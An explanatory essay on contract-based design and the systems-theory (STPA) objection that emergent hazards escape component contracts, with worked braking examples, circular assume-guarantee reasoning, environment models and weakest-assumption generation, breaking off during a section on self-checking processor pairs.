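# Whether explicit environment and interaction models let contract-based design capture emergent hazards

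## Contracts, hazards and the systems-theory objection

In contract-based design, engineers of complex systems, such as cars, aircraft and their control software, give each component a contract, which formally states how the component will behave if its surroundings behave in a specified way. They check each component against its contract, and separately check that the contracts together ensure the whole system does what it must. Safety analysts in the systems-theory tradition start instead from the whole system and look for ways it could cause harm. They object that many accidents arise from interactions between components that all work as specified. On their account, these dangers, called emergent hazards, do not appear in any component's contract. Researchers in formal verification, who use mathematical proof to establish properties of systems, reply that a model can include the surroundings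 too.

### Contracts

Contract-based design comes from software engineering, where Bertrand Meyer popularized "design by contract" for ordinary programs. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*, say that contracts for physical systems boomed in the 2000s and that the demand came from supply chains. A carmaker, for example, buys subsystems from suppliers who use different methods and hardware, and discovers incompatibilities late. According to a 2008 market survey reprinted in the paper, 63 percent of tasks in automotive system integration, test and verification were delayed.

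The notation is short. Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Pacti*, which presents a software tool for calculating with contracts, start from the set of all conceivable behaviors of a system. A behavior is a complete record of how every variable (speed, gap, brake pressure) changes over time. A component M is the set of behaviors that one can observe from it, and a property such as "the two cars never touch" is the set of behaviors in which that is true. A contract is a pair (A, G) of an assumption and a guarantee. M satisfies the contract if it delivers G in every environment that meets A, which comes to

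A ∩ M ⊆ G.

Suppose one car follows another, both at 20 meters per second, with a gap of 12 meters. The follower's braking controller reacts after half a second and then brakes at 6 m/s². Its contract assumes A, "the car ahead never brakes harder than 6 m/s²", and guarantees G, "no collision". If the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s², the follower travels 10 meters before it starts braking, and both cars then need the same distance to stop, so 2 meters remain and the controller satisfies the contract. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² instead, it stops in 25 meters while the follower needs about 43, so the gap is about 6 meters too short. The controller has still satisfied its contract, because the car ahead broke the assumption. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka, 2026) makes this explicit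 by writing every contract in "saturated" form, which enlarges the guarantee to "G holds or A does not" and so includes the crash at 8 m/s².

A second way to satisfy a contract without being safe is for the component and its environment to have no behavior in common. Westman and Nyberg (2017), in *Conditions of contracts for separating responsibilities in heterogeneous systems*, point out that the guarantee then holds trivially. For example, if a model of the controller rules out any braking by the car ahead and is combined with a model of a car that does brake, no behavior satisfies both models, and the empty set is a subset of every guarantee. The usual protection is to sort variables into inputs and outputs and require every component to accept any input. Equations for mechanical parts often do not determine which variable drives which, so Westman and Nyberg add conditions on the component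 and environment that ensure at least one shared behavior.

Composition means running components together, so that each is part of the other's environment:

M₁ || M₂ = M₁ ∩ M₂.

When two components are composed, only behaviors that both allow remain. Contracts can be composed too, and one component's guarantee can then discharge another's assumption. Suppose a radar unit guarantees accurate distance readings as long as there is no heavy rain, and the braking controller assumes accurate readings and a car ahead that brakes at 6 m/s² or less. The radar's guarantee discharges the controller's assumption about readings, so the pair needs to assume only the absence of heavy rain and the limit on the other car's braking.

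Refinement is the test for whether one contract can stand in for another. For saturated contracts,

C₂ ≼ C₁ if A₂ ⊇ A₁ and G₂ ⊆ G₁.

*A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) describes the more refined contract as the one with the stronger guarantee and the looser assumption. A controller that handles braking of up to 8 m/s² and never comes closer than one meter can therefore replace the one in the example without anyone rechecking the rest of the car. Refinement also relates the components to the whole vehicle. If the composition of all component contracts refines the vehicle's contract, suppliers can build their parts independently, knowing in advance that the assembled parts will meet that contract.

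This works less smoothly when components make assumptions about each other. Suppose two cars in neighboring lanes each have the contract "I keep to my lane as long as the other car keeps to its lane". If both swerve at the same moment and collide, both contracts still hold, because each car's assumption about the other was broken. Kanno and colleagues prove exactly when such circular assumptions are safe, for networks in which the overall requirement is the conjunction of the local ones. Any behavior that meets a component's own specification must also satisfy what its neighbors assume about it, and no chain of assumptions that others can break may lead back to its starting point. The two cars violate the second condition. An older remedy requires each component to keep its guarantee for one time step longer than its assumption has held, so that neither car can swerve first, but Kanno and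 colleagues know of no general method for building controllers with that property. The Pacti tool simply rejects the composition of two components that drive each other's inputs if the assumptions of both depend on those inputs. Systems theorists also expect accidents to come from feedback between components.

### Hazards and control structures

The systems-theory side has its own method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a loss as anything unacceptable to stakeholders, such as death, injury, property damage or a failed mission. It defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss in worst-case environmental conditions. For an automated car, "the vehicle does not keep a safe distance from obstacles" is a hazard. Brake failure is only a possible cause of that hazard, and a wet road is an environmental condition that designers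 don't control.

A contract imposes requirements only in environments that satisfy its assumptions A, whereas the STPA definition of a hazard refers to worst-case environmental conditions, whether or not anyone assumed them. Following 12 meters behind a car that can brake at 8 m/s² is hazardous in the STPA sense, even though the controller satisfies its contract.

A control structure is a map of who and what controls what. Controllers send actions down to what they control and receive feedback from it, and each has a process model, which is its picture of the current state of what it controls. For an automated taxi service, the map might run from a regulator through the operating company and a remote operator to the driving software, and from there to the brakes. Leveson and Thomas insist that the map is not an executable model and does not assume that controllers' commands will be carried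 out. An arrow from the remote operator to the car shows that the operator can send a command, and the analysis then considers whether the car will carry it out.

STPA has four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that lead to them and the constraints that would rule those hazards out. Then they draw the control structure. Next they examine each control action for circumstances in which the action, or its absence, would cause a hazard. Finally they construct scenarios that explain how this could happen, through false feedback, a flawed requirement, a broken part or a correct command that is not executed. The *Handbook* works through the braking of a landing aircraft. From the hazard "aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground" the analysts derive the constraint that deceleration must begin within a set time of landing. They assign automatic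 braking to a brake control unit and conclude that the unit needs feedback showing that the aircraft has landed, for instance from switches that detect weight on the wheels. STPA thus produces a set of requirements, which Leveson and Thomas expect engineers to be able to turn into formal specifications.

### Leveson's argument

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, puts the objection most compactly in *Are you sure your software will not kill anyone?* (Leveson, 2020), a Communications of the ACM column that draws on nearly forty years of work on safety-critical systems. The column covers testing, simulation and formal verification in general and does not discuss contracts, but its argument applies to them too. The argument runs as follows, with further cases from the *Handbook*.

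1. Safety is a property of a whole system in its surroundings, and nobody can establish it by examining components in isolation.
2. Accidents occur in which no component fails and every component satisfies its requirements.
3. Virtually all accidents that involve software stem from unsafe requirements, not from software that departs from its requirements.
4. Formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent with each other.

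Therefore, proving that each component meets its specification does not address the main source of software-related accidents, so effort should go into finding the right requirements.

Leveson illustrates the claim about whole systems with a gun, which is harmless when fired in an empty desert but dangerous in a crowded mall, though it is equally reliable in both. Her engineering example is the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial reference software, which was safe in that launcher but led to an explosion when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5. Both examples count against methods that ignore a system's surroundings, but it is not obvious that contracts ignore them. If the contract's assumptions, A, had included the Ariane 4's flight conditions, the reuse would have raised the question of whether the Ariane 5 satisfied A.

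Accidents can happen without failures, as many cases in the *Handbook* show. The Mars Polar Lander was designed to shut down its descent engines when sensors in its legs detected touchdown. The legs also produced false signals while they unfolded. Engineers expected this noise, but the software requirements did not mention it, so the software treated the noise as a landing and cut the engines 40 meters above the surface. In Washington State, a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device disabled the cars during a ferry crossing, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

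The claim about requirements is empirical, and it rests largely on testimony. Leveson reports that among the hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen, none involved a faulty implementation of requirements that were correct, complete and safe. She gives no sampling method, and almost any set of requirements can be called incomplete after an accident, because one can nearly always find a requirement that would have prevented it. A follow-up column in Communications of the ACM, by the developers of STPA, makes the more careful claim that "many, if not most" such accidents occurred while the software worked exactly as specified. It also cites Tony Hoare, who comes from the other side of the debate as a founder of formal methods, and who said in 1996 that failures had nearly always come from "inadequate analysis of requirements or inadequate management control". The weaker claim is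 enough for the argument, because if even half of these accidents begin in the requirements, checking code against requirements will miss half of them.

Few verification researchers would contest that a proof relates one model to another, and M, A and G are all models. Leveson's more serious objection is that complete discrete mathematical models of complex physical systems do not exist. Completeness is a greater obstacle than discreteness, because the contract theory that Westman and Nyberg build on also supports continuous-time dynamics. But a proof about one hazard only needs a model that contains everything relevant to that hazard. This is a smaller demand, though nobody can certify from inside the model that it has been met.

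Contracts also differ somewhat from the kind of decomposition that the *Handbook* criticizes. Leveson and Thomas list the conditions under which analyzing parts separately gives correct results for the whole: the parts operate independently, they act the same alone as in the system, they have no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and their interactions can be studied in pairs. They criticize techniques such as fault trees, which combine the failure probabilities of components into a figure for the system. Contracts do not require components to be independent, because their assumptions state how each component depends on its neighbors. But feedback loops are still a problem for contracts, as in the circular assumptions that let both cars swerve.

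The conclusion that contracts cannot capture emergent hazards does not follow from the four premises without a fifth, that the models in the proof describe only the designed components. Leveson says that no adequate model of the controlled physical process exists, but that is a claim about completeness, and verification researchers can accept it and still include much of the process in their models.

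The two camps disagree less about the priority of requirements than the column suggests. Leveson had claimed that a National Academies report recommended building the software architecture first and generating the requirements afterwards. The report's editors, Jackson, Millett and colleagues, replied in a letter to the magazine that the report called for safety requirements to shape the design and supported her arguments, and Leveson withdrew the claim.

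### The reply from verification

Verification researchers answer that a model can include more than the component under design. Incer and colleagues treat the environment as a component, a set of behaviors like any other, so an engineer can model the car ahead, the rain and the pedestrian, compose them with the controller, and try to prove G for the combination. In *Contract-Based Reasoning*, Quinton, Graf and Passerone (2010) define a component's contract to include its interaction with the environment and an abstract description of the environment's expected behavior. Benveniste and colleagues identify incomplete descriptions of the environment as a recurrent reason for costly rework between manufacturers and suppliers, which is close to Leveson's own diagnosis. They recommend contracts because designers must state assumptions when they write them that would otherwise stay hidden. An engineer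 can also model the control structure this way, treating each controller on the map, human or automated, as a component whose possible actions the proof has to cover.

This reply depends on three separate questions: whether a contract can express the interaction, whether anyone will think to express it, and whether the model matches the world.

Expressing the hazard is the most tractable part, though it took some work. In the theory that Westman and Nyberg set out to extend, a contract can mention only the component's own ports, the variables at its interface. A braking controller has a distance reading and a brake command at its interface, whereas a collision concerns the positions of two cars. The road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 requires engineers to define hazards by what is observable at the vehicle level, so a contract restricted to the controller's ports cannot express the hazard.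 Westman and Nyberg therefore let assumptions and guarantees range over quantities in the environment. The assumptions then describe how sensors translate the world into inputs, how actuators translate outputs into physical effects, and how the rest of nature behaves, while the guarantee is a statement about the world. The Mars Polar Lander fits this pattern. If the assumptions include "unfolding legs may signal touchdown" and the guarantee is "the engines run until the lander is on the ground", the proof fails, and the accident is a counterexample.

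Human operators fit less well, and the follow-up column in Communications of the ACM says that no formal model of engineered systems together with their operators exists. Control structures are limited too, since by the *Handbook*'s own account they usually do not capture purely physical relations, such as the closeness of two parts or the spread of a fire.

However, nothing in the notation prompts an engineer to write the line about unfolding legs. People on the Mars project knew about the noise, but it never reached the software requirements. In the rental car case, probably no one at the company had thought of ferries. Benveniste and colleagues argue that thinking in terms of assumptions reveals incompatibilities early, and they cite industrial partners in SPEEDS, a European project, who credited contracts with substantially better requirements. That is encouraging, but it is the participants'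 own judgment, and requirements can improve without anyone finding hazards.

STPA is meant to fill this gap, but Leveson's texts differ on how far it does. The *Handbook* says STPA can identify early in development "unknown unknowns" that used to surface only in operation, and that in every comparison it found all the causal scenarios that older methods found and many more. In the 2020 column, Leveson writes that engineers have no way to determine what the unknown unknowns are, and faults simulation for covering only what its builders thought of. The two statements are compatible if STPA helps analysts think of more scenarios but never all of them. In that case, STPA shares the limit she finds in simulation. The requirements it produces are also a natural starting point for contracts. Whether anyone could in principle anticipate every emergent hazard depends partly on what emergence means.

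An engineer may also foresee an interaction but describe it wrongly. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after landing but are dangerous in the air, so the software lets pilots use them only when it has evidence that the aircraft is on the ground, such as weight on the wheels and wheel speed. The *Handbook* recounts a landing on a very wet runway where the wheels hydroplaned. The software did not register the landing, the reversers stayed locked, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. In Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev touched down softly in a crosswind and its weight switches stayed inactive. The crew, expecting reverse thrust, called for high engine power, and the aircraft accelerated forward and hit an embankment. The designers had considered how runway, wheels and software interact, but a contract that falsely assumed "an aircraft on the ground loads its wheel switches" would still have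 passed every proof.

The difficulty is the condition E ⊆ A, which requires the environment E to stay within the assumption A. A proof can establish this for a model of the environment but not for an actual runway. The worry predates Leveson's column, and the blogger egdaylight traces it to Brian Cantwell Smith's 1985 paper "The Limits of Correctness". Westman and Nyberg, whose running example is a client who outsources a component to a supplier, make the client responsible for the condition on the environment, which the client must secure by some means other than the supplier's proof. Checking the condition once is not enough. According to the follow-up column, almost all accidents come after some kind of change, and many changes in hardware, human behavior or surroundings are unplanned. An assumption about traffic that was true on the day of the proof can therefore be false a few years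 later, even if nobody has modified the car.

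## How the environment and the control structure become components

Engineers include a system's environment in a proof by replacing a contract's assumption with a component that represents the environment. Shankar (1997) proposed this method for concurrent software in *Lazy Compositional Verification*. Rushby (2011) adopted it for safety-critical systems in *Composing Safe Systems*, where he examines how far engineers can establish the safety of a whole system from proofs about its parts.

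### Replacing the assumption

The method has three steps. M is the controller, G the required property, and S the real surroundings.

1. Write an environment model E, a component that can do everything the engineers expect of the surroundings.
2. Prove that the controller and the model together have the property: M || E ⊆ G.
3. Show that the real surroundings refine the model, which means that every behavior of S is also a behavior of E: S ⊆ E.

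Composition is intersection, so M ∩ S ⊆ M ∩ E ⊆ G, and the controller has the property in the real surroundings too.

For the controller that follows 12 meters behind another car, E could be a car that starts at 20 m/s and may brake at any moment, decelerating at up to 6 m/s². This worst-case model allows a set of behaviors without assigning them probabilities, so one proof covers a car ahead that brakes gently, suddenly or never. If the car ahead is automated and its maker has limited its braking, the third step can also be a proof. If a human drives it, S ⊆ E is an empirical claim, and it is still difficult to establish that the real environment satisfies the assumptions.

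Replacing the assumption A with a component E changes little in set notation, where E could be A under another name, but it has practical benefits. A component can have memory and react to the controller, so a driver who starts braking 1.5 seconds after seeing brake lights is easier to describe as a small machine than as a condition on inputs. Engineers can also assemble E from parts. The main advantage, according to Shankar, is that engineers can wait to prove that other components meet expectations until the design of those components has enough detail. Rushby adds that the designers of M need not know which component will replace E, although they still have to postulate a suitable E, by hand or with the help of a search.

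Composing contracts can also reveal conditions that nobody wrote down. Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, extended the Pacti tool to contracts about behavior over time and tried it on an emergency-braking system with mostly illustrative numbers. A supervisor commands the vehicle's speed based on the distance d, in meters, to an obstacle. When no warning is active, the supervisor may command as little as d/10 m/s, but the vehicle's contract assumes at least 2 m/s whenever the supervisor selects the moving mode. A warning is guaranteed only when the obstacle is within 15 meters. With an obstacle 18 meters away and no warning, the supervisor may therefore command 1.8 m/s, which breaks the vehicle's assumption. The tool calculated a condition on the environment that neither component's contract contains, namely that the obstacle is at least 20 meters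 away whenever no warning is active.

The tool can also work in the other direction, deriving a contract for a missing supervisor from a target for the whole system and a contract for the vehicle. The target required a clearance of one meter after a one-second step. Allowing for the tracking error of 0.5 m/s, the derived contract limited the command to at most d − 1.5. Both calculations together took about a second. But the environment in this study consists of one obstacle ahead and the associated warnings. It does not include a car behind the vehicle, and calculations on these contracts could not have introduced one.

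### Components that rely on each other

Two designed components often serve as each other's environment, which makes their assumptions circular, like those of the two cars in neighboring lanes.

Amla, Emerson and colleagues (2003), in *Abstract Patterns of Compositional Reasoning*, give a rule for when such a circle is legitimate. To show that M₁ || M₂ has property G, engineers write a simple stand-in for each component, E₁ and E₂, and prove

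M₁ || E₂ ⊆ E₁,

E₁ || M₂ ⊆ E₂,

E₁ || E₂ ⊆ G.

The three inclusions mean that each component behaves as its own stand-in allows when it runs with the stand-in for the other, and that the two stand-ins together ensure G. Proving them is not enough, because an engineer could choose the empty set for both stand-ins and all three would hold for any components. So the rule also requires that one stand-in does not block the other component. For example, E₁ must let M₂ start in any of its initial states and take any next step that M₂ could take on its own.

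With this condition, the argument works by induction over time. Suppose that both components have so far behaved as their stand-ins allow. Since E₁ cannot block M₂'s next step, the second inclusion guarantees that this step is within E₂. The first inclusion then guarantees that M₁'s step is within E₁. So neither component can be the first to violate its stand-in. The two cars in neighboring lanes do not meet the condition, because the stand-in "car 1 keeps to its lane" excludes the step in which both cars swerve at once, but car 2's contract permits that step.

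Continuous time has no next step, so the induction needs a substitute. Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud (2024), in *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties*, require each guarantee to hold at the start and to outlast its assumption by at least a moment. Their counterexample shows why. In its continuous part, a component's output x grows at a rate equal to the cube root of its input. If the output starts at zero, it stays there while the input is zero, so the component satisfies the contract "output zero as long as input zero". When the output is connected to the input, the equation still allows x to remain at zero, but it also allows x = (2t/3)^(3/2), which leaves zero without external input and reaches 1 after 1.5 seconds.

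Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud also show how to repair some contracts of this kind by leaving a margin between what each component guarantees and what its neighbor assumes. Any positive margin is enough for outputs that never jump, and the margin must exceed β for outputs that jump by at most β. Suppose each of the two cars guarantees to stay 30 centimeters inside its lane as long as the other stays in its own lane. Cars cannot jump sideways, so neither can cross the line while both guarantees are in force, and it does no harm that each guarantee depends on the other car's behavior.

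All of this concerns safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. The rule fails for liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens or keeps happening. In an example from Amla and colleagues, two components each control a variable, x or y, that is either 0 or 1, and each copies the other's last value. If either variable equals 1 infinitely often, so does the other, so circular reasoning leads to the conclusion that both do. But if both start at 0, they stay at 0 forever. Two automated cars at a junction, each programmed to move off once the other has, would stand still for the same reason.

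The repair adds a check on the behaviors that the circular proof may have skipped. If a behavior of one of the components satisfies the safety part of G, it must also satisfy all of G or conform to at least one of the stand-ins. The behavior in which both variables stay at 0 does neither, so the check fails and blocks the false conclusion. Amla and colleagues prove that the extended rule is sound, and complete in the sense that suitable stand-ins exist for every true conclusion within their framework, though an engineer still has to find them.

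### Three components and the missing interaction

Proofs about pairs of components do not establish what a third component will do. Rushby's lecture slides *On Emergent Misbehavior* describe this pattern using components A, B and C and properties P and Q.

A || B delivers P,

A || C delivers Q,

A || B || C violates P.

Some behavior of C, perhaps a failure, affects the interaction between A and B, so P is false even though A and B behave correctly and C does everything Q requires. Rushby uses this to explain why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete airplanes and engines.

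In set notation, a property P that holds for A || B should also hold for A || B || C, because adding C can only remove behaviors. P can fail for A || B || C only if its proof used a model of A or B that left out behavior that only C provokes. Rushby also calls these cases "overlooked assumptions", and in the three-step method they are failures of S ⊆ E. This gives some support to the verification side, because the notation can express the hazard, but an engineer still has to know in advance that C matters.

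Rushby divides unanticipated interactions into those that use an unforeseen pathway and those that involve unforeseen behavior along a known pathway. Engineers can address unforeseen pathways inside a computer system by partitioning, which protects programs on shared hardware from each other as if each had its own machine. Modern aircraft run many critical functions on the same computers and networks, where a faulty program might write into another's memory, monopolize the processor or transmit over other traffic. Small operating-system layers called separation kernels prevent this on processors, and additional network components limit when and how often each program may transmit. The configuration specifying an aircraft's permitted connections runs to many megabytes.

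Partitioning also preserves established properties when engineers add new components to a system, which is what fails to happen in the three-component pattern. But on its own it can only prevent unwanted information flow, and most safety properties also depend on what the programs compute. Partitioning also cannot block interactions through the physical plant. Rushby's example is Concorde, where a burst tire could damage a fuel tank, and the same limit applies to cars that share a road.

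Rushby suggests handling unforeseen behavior along known pathways with wrappers and monitors, which limit or watch what a component sends, together with proofs that the intended interactions are correct. Wrappers and monitors reduce the frequency or severity of failures, often by turning a malfunction into a clean shutdown, but do not eliminate them. A clean shutdown is useful in an aircraft with spare systems, but can itself be a hazard for a car in fast traffic.

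A system can also fail when its model includes every interaction, because nobody stated the property that matters. Rushby calls such properties unanticipated requirements. Trying to verify the property would have exposed the failure.

### Two cars and an obstacle

A braking example illustrates the pattern. The ego vehicle, the automated car under analysis, travels at 20 m/s, and a second car follows 20 meters behind at the same speed. A stationary obstacle appears 30 meters ahead of the ego vehicle, which starts braking immediately. After a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the second car brakes at 6 m/s².

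A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. To stop within 30 meters, the ego vehicle therefore needs

a ≥ 20² / (2 × 30) ≈ 6.7 m/s².

Suppose that its brakes can deliver this. It stops in time, and its contract, "never hit what is ahead", holds. Meanwhile the follower travels 20 × 1.5 = 30 meters before it starts braking and another 20² / (2 × 6) ≈ 33.3 meters while it brakes, 63.3 meters in all. The ego vehicle has moved only 30 meters, so the follower would need a gap of

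63.3 − 30 = 33.3 m.

(The figure equals the braking distance only because the follower's reaction distance happens to match the distance to the obstacle.) The follower has 20 meters, so it hits the ego vehicle about 2.7 seconds after the ego vehicle starts braking. At impact, the follower is still traveling at nearly 13 m/s and the ego vehicle at 2 m/s.

In Rushby's pattern, the ego vehicle is A, the follower B and the obstacle C. Without the obstacle, the follower can avoid a collision as long as the ego vehicle takes at least 43.3 meters to stop, which means braking at no more than about 4.6 m/s². An engineer who models only these two cars and assumes braking within that limit will prove that they never collide. A similar proof for the ego vehicle and the obstacle alone requires braking of at least 6.7 m/s², so no single braking rate satisfies both conditions.

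If the follower is made a component of the environment, the contract can require both that the ego vehicle hits nothing ahead and that nothing hits it from behind. The contract language must be able to express conditions on the positions of other cars, as that of *ScenicProver* (2025) can. The joint contract is realizable if some controller can fulfill it in every environment that the assumption allows. At 20 m/s it is unrealizable, whatever braking profile the controller uses, because the follower needs 63.3 meters to stop even if it starts reacting at the first possible moment, and the ego vehicle can free at most 20 + 30 = 50 meters for it.

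With the same distances but a lower common speed v, the follower has room to stop if

1.5v + v²/12 ≤ 50.

Multiplying by 12 and rearranging gives v² + 18v − 600 ≤ 0, so

v ≤ −9 + √681 ≈ 17.1 m/s.

At this speed the ego vehicle uses all 30 meters to stop, braking at about 4.9 m/s², and the follower stops directly behind it with no gap between them. Comparing the stopping points is enough because the follower is the faster car until the ego vehicle stops, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped.

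The larger model has turned a collision that the original contract did not mention into a speed limit. However, the limit depends on the gap between the vehicles, which the follower controls. If the gap is 15 meters instead of 20, the limit falls to about 15.9 m/s. The ego vehicle's controller therefore needs a rear-facing sensor and a rule for slowing gradually when someone follows too closely, neither of which would have appeared in a contract about the road ahead.

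Something similar happened on a public road in Las Vegas in April 2024. A test vehicle operated by the robotaxi developer Zoox braked unnecessarily hard for a bicyclist alongside, and a motorcycle that was accelerating, apparently to overtake, hit the vehicle from behind. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2025), lists a recall of up to 258 vehicles whose software could brake hard unexpectedly, for example when a motorcyclist rapidly approached from behind. NHTSA had investigated four collisions, all with vulnerable road users, and recorded injuries in three. Unlike in the worked example, the hard braking in Las Vegas was unnecessary, so a better prediction of the cyclist's path might have prevented the crash without any model of the motorcycle.

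The example assumes that the obstacle is real and that the ego vehicle detects it perfectly. It also leaves out steering, although a free lane beside the obstacle might make the joint contract realizable at 20 m/s. There is no third car behind the follower, and the road has the same grip for everyone. The contract treats all collisions alike, so when it is unrealizable, it provides no basis for choosing between hitting the obstacle slowly and being hit from behind. The follower always reacts in 1.5 seconds, but a real driver may be looking at a phone, and a motorcyclist may be speeding up. The environment model has to limit other people's behavior somehow, because allowing a follower who never brakes would make the contract unrealizable at any speed. Published formulas for safe following distance are one way to set that limit.

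### Operators in the control structure

An engineer can include a human controller in a proof by listing in the model what the person may do and under what conditions, without a theory of what the person is thinking.

In *Designing Critical Systems using Hierarchical STPA and Event-B*, Salehi Fathabadi, Snook and colleagues apply STPA and formal modeling to a secure room with a door, a card reader and a fingerprint reader. They describe STPA as methodical but dependent on human judgment, and formal modeling as rigorous but lacking guidance about what to model, so they use each to supply what the other lacks. They first list control actions, such as "user enters", in an STPA-style table, then turn them into events in a formal model written in the Event-B language. In the model, "user enters" may occur only if the user is authorized, and a theorem prover checks that everyone inside is always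 authorized.

This first model does not specify what keeps unauthorized people out. Salehi Fathabadi and colleagues therefore refine it, adding a door, then a lock, then cards and fingerprints, and repeat the analysis for each new component. Some of the more useful findings concerned the human users. A user may leave the door open, so the analysts added an alarm. When they tried to formally verify the model with the door, they also had to revisit their informal assumptions about tailgating, in which an unauthorized person slips in behind an authorized one. The system is small and well studied, and few human actions are relevant to it.

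A remote operator who advises an automated taxi would become a component in much the same way. Suppose the operator sees video that is half a second old, takes a second to decide, and sends "proceed" only if the picture shows a clear road. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s covers 2.25 meters in the 1.5 seconds between the camera capturing the picture and the command arriving. If the proof includes this delay, it fails for a car that obeys every command. The counterexample is a correct decision based on old feedback, one of the causes analysts look for in STPA. The engineers can then require the car to check the road itself before it moves.

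The operator model could also allow any command at any time. This is more likely to cover what real operators do, and it avoids having to predict their judgment. But it shifts the burden of safety from the operator to the car, which must remain safe whatever the operator commands. A contract that requires this may be unrealizable if the car depends on the operator to recognize a danger.

### Assumptions for every context and for one

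As the environment model grows, it includes more than one kind of assumption. A car's brakes must respond wherever it drives, but assumptions about road grip or following distance differ between a dry highway and a snowy street. Sljivo, Jaradat and colleagues separate the two kinds in *Deriving Safety Contracts to Support Architecture Design of Safety Critical Systems*. The assumptions of a strong contract must hold in every context where the component is used. A weak contract describes behavior in one context, and its guarantee applies only when its own assumptions and all the strong contracts are satisfied.

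Sljivo and colleagues use the example of an aircraft's wheel-braking system, which must issue a braking command within 10 milliseconds. One weak contract assumes a particular processor platform and compiler, and delays of at most 4 milliseconds in the hydraulics, 4 in the brake control unit, 0.1 for communication and 1 for the emergency mode. These delays total 9.1 milliseconds, which leaves 0.9 to spare. If engineers replace the processor, they can see from the contract which timing evidence they have to renew. Sljivo and colleagues reserve strong contracts for how a safety kernel handles faults, since the kernel is simple and independent enough to need few assumptions about its context.

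In the two-car example, a strong contract could assume working brakes and guarantee that the ego vehicle never drives too fast to stop within the distance it can see. The speed limit of 17.1 m/s would belong to a weak contract for dry roads. On packed snow, where both cars might brake at only 3 m/s², the same calculation gives a limit of about 13.4 m/s, which engineers would put in a second weak contract. Snow makes the dry-road contract's assumptions false, which is tolerable as long as the car stops relying on that contract's guarantee, whereas a strong assumption must never be violated.

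The distinction makes it clearer which assumptions need attention when the context changes, but it does not help engineers find them. Sljivo and colleagues derive contracts from a fault tree, a diagram that traces a dangerous event back to combinations of causes. They had to add the assumptions about platform and compiler because the causal analysis had not provided them. They conclude that engineers can judge the completeness of a set of contracts only against a reference such as a failure analysis, which may itself be incomplete. If an analysis of the ego vehicle considered only the road ahead, the resulting contracts could be complete by this standard and still omit the vehicle behind.

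## Deriving the assumptions instead of guessing them

Engineers who write assumptions by hand can include only what they have thought of. Several tools instead take a model of the component and the property it must keep, and calculate what the surroundings have to do. This is the most direct reply to the objection that designers must foresee every interaction, because the calculation can return conditions that no designer had in mind.

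### The weakest assumption

These tools aim for the weakest assumption, the least restrictive condition on the environment under which a given component still meets its guarantee. Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer, in *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification*, start from the observation that a component has to work only in specific environments, although the usual check covers all possible ones. Zhang, Garlan and Kang (2020), in *A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems*, build on their method. They define the weakest assumption W of a component M for a guarantee G by requiring that, for every environment E,

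M || E ⊆ G if and only if E ⊆ W.

An ordinary assumption is sufficient for the component to keep its guarantee. W is also necessary, so any environment that violates W can make the component break its guarantee.

Take the controller that follows 12 meters behind another car at 20 m/s and assumes that the car ahead never brakes harder than 6 m/s². If the car ahead brakes at a constant rate b, it stops in 200/b meters, while the follower needs about 43.3. A collision is impossible as long as

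12 + 200/b ≥ 43.3, so b ≤ 6.4 m/s² (roughly).

The handwritten assumption was therefore slightly stricter than necessary. W is also a set of behaviors rather than a single limit. It includes a car braking at 8 m/s² for half a second and then holding a constant speed, because this shrinks the gap by only about 2.3 meters.

A program can construct W for finite-state models. Zhang and colleagues use the example of a radiation therapy machine similar to the Therac-25, whose design flaw caused overdoses that killed several patients. The operator presses X for X-rays or E for an electron beam, confirms with Enter and fires with B, and can press Up to go back and correct a choice. X-rays use a current roughly 100 times higher than the electron beam does, so a part called the spreader must be in place to weaken them. The construction has four steps.

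1. Run the machine model alongside a watcher that enters an error state when an X-ray fires without the spreader. Hide all actions that the operator does not take part in.
2. Treat a state as an error too if hidden actions alone can lead from it to the error, since no operator could prevent that.
3. Merge the states that the operator cannot tell apart. If the same keys may lead either to a safe state or to an error, count the result as an error.
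4. Delete the error states. What remains is W.

Suppose the operator chooses X-rays by mistake and presses X, Up, E, Enter. The spreader has moved away, but the machine may still be switching beams, and the operator cannot see whether it has finished. W therefore forbids B at this point. The sequence follows from the state machines, so nobody has to anticipate it.

The merging step can make the model exponentially larger. Rushby suggests automata learning as an alternative for components that already exist as concrete state machines. The L* algorithm builds a candidate for W from the answers to two kinds of query.

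A membership query tests whether one sequence of environment actions, such as X, Enter, B, belongs to W. A model checker, which searches a model's behaviors for violations, tries the component on that sequence. The sequence belongs to W if no run breaks G. L* groups sequences that have received the same answers for every continuation tried so far and makes each group a state of a candidate machine A.

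An equivalence query tests the whole candidate assumption A. The model checker tests whether M || A ⊆ G, and any counterexample is a sequence that A wrongly permits, which L* uses to refine A. If the test succeeds and engineers have a model S of the actual surroundings, the model checker also tests whether S ⊆ A. If S can produce a sequence that A forbids, either the component breaks G on that sequence and the engineers have found a fault, or the component satisfies G and A was too strict, so L* refines A again. Each refinement adds at least one state, and no candidate has more states than the smallest machine for W, so the loop ends. It often ends before A reaches W, with an assumption that permits everything S can do but is stricter than W.

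### The self-checking pair

Early in a design there may be no concrete state machine to learn from. For this case Rushby uses a form of model checking that can leave functions undefined. A single search then covers every function the component might compute. His example is a self-checking pair, a common protection against random hardware faults. Two identical processors perform the same calculation and a checker compares the results. If the results agree, the checker passes one on. Otherwise it raises a fault flag, the pair shuts down, and higher-level fault management takes over.

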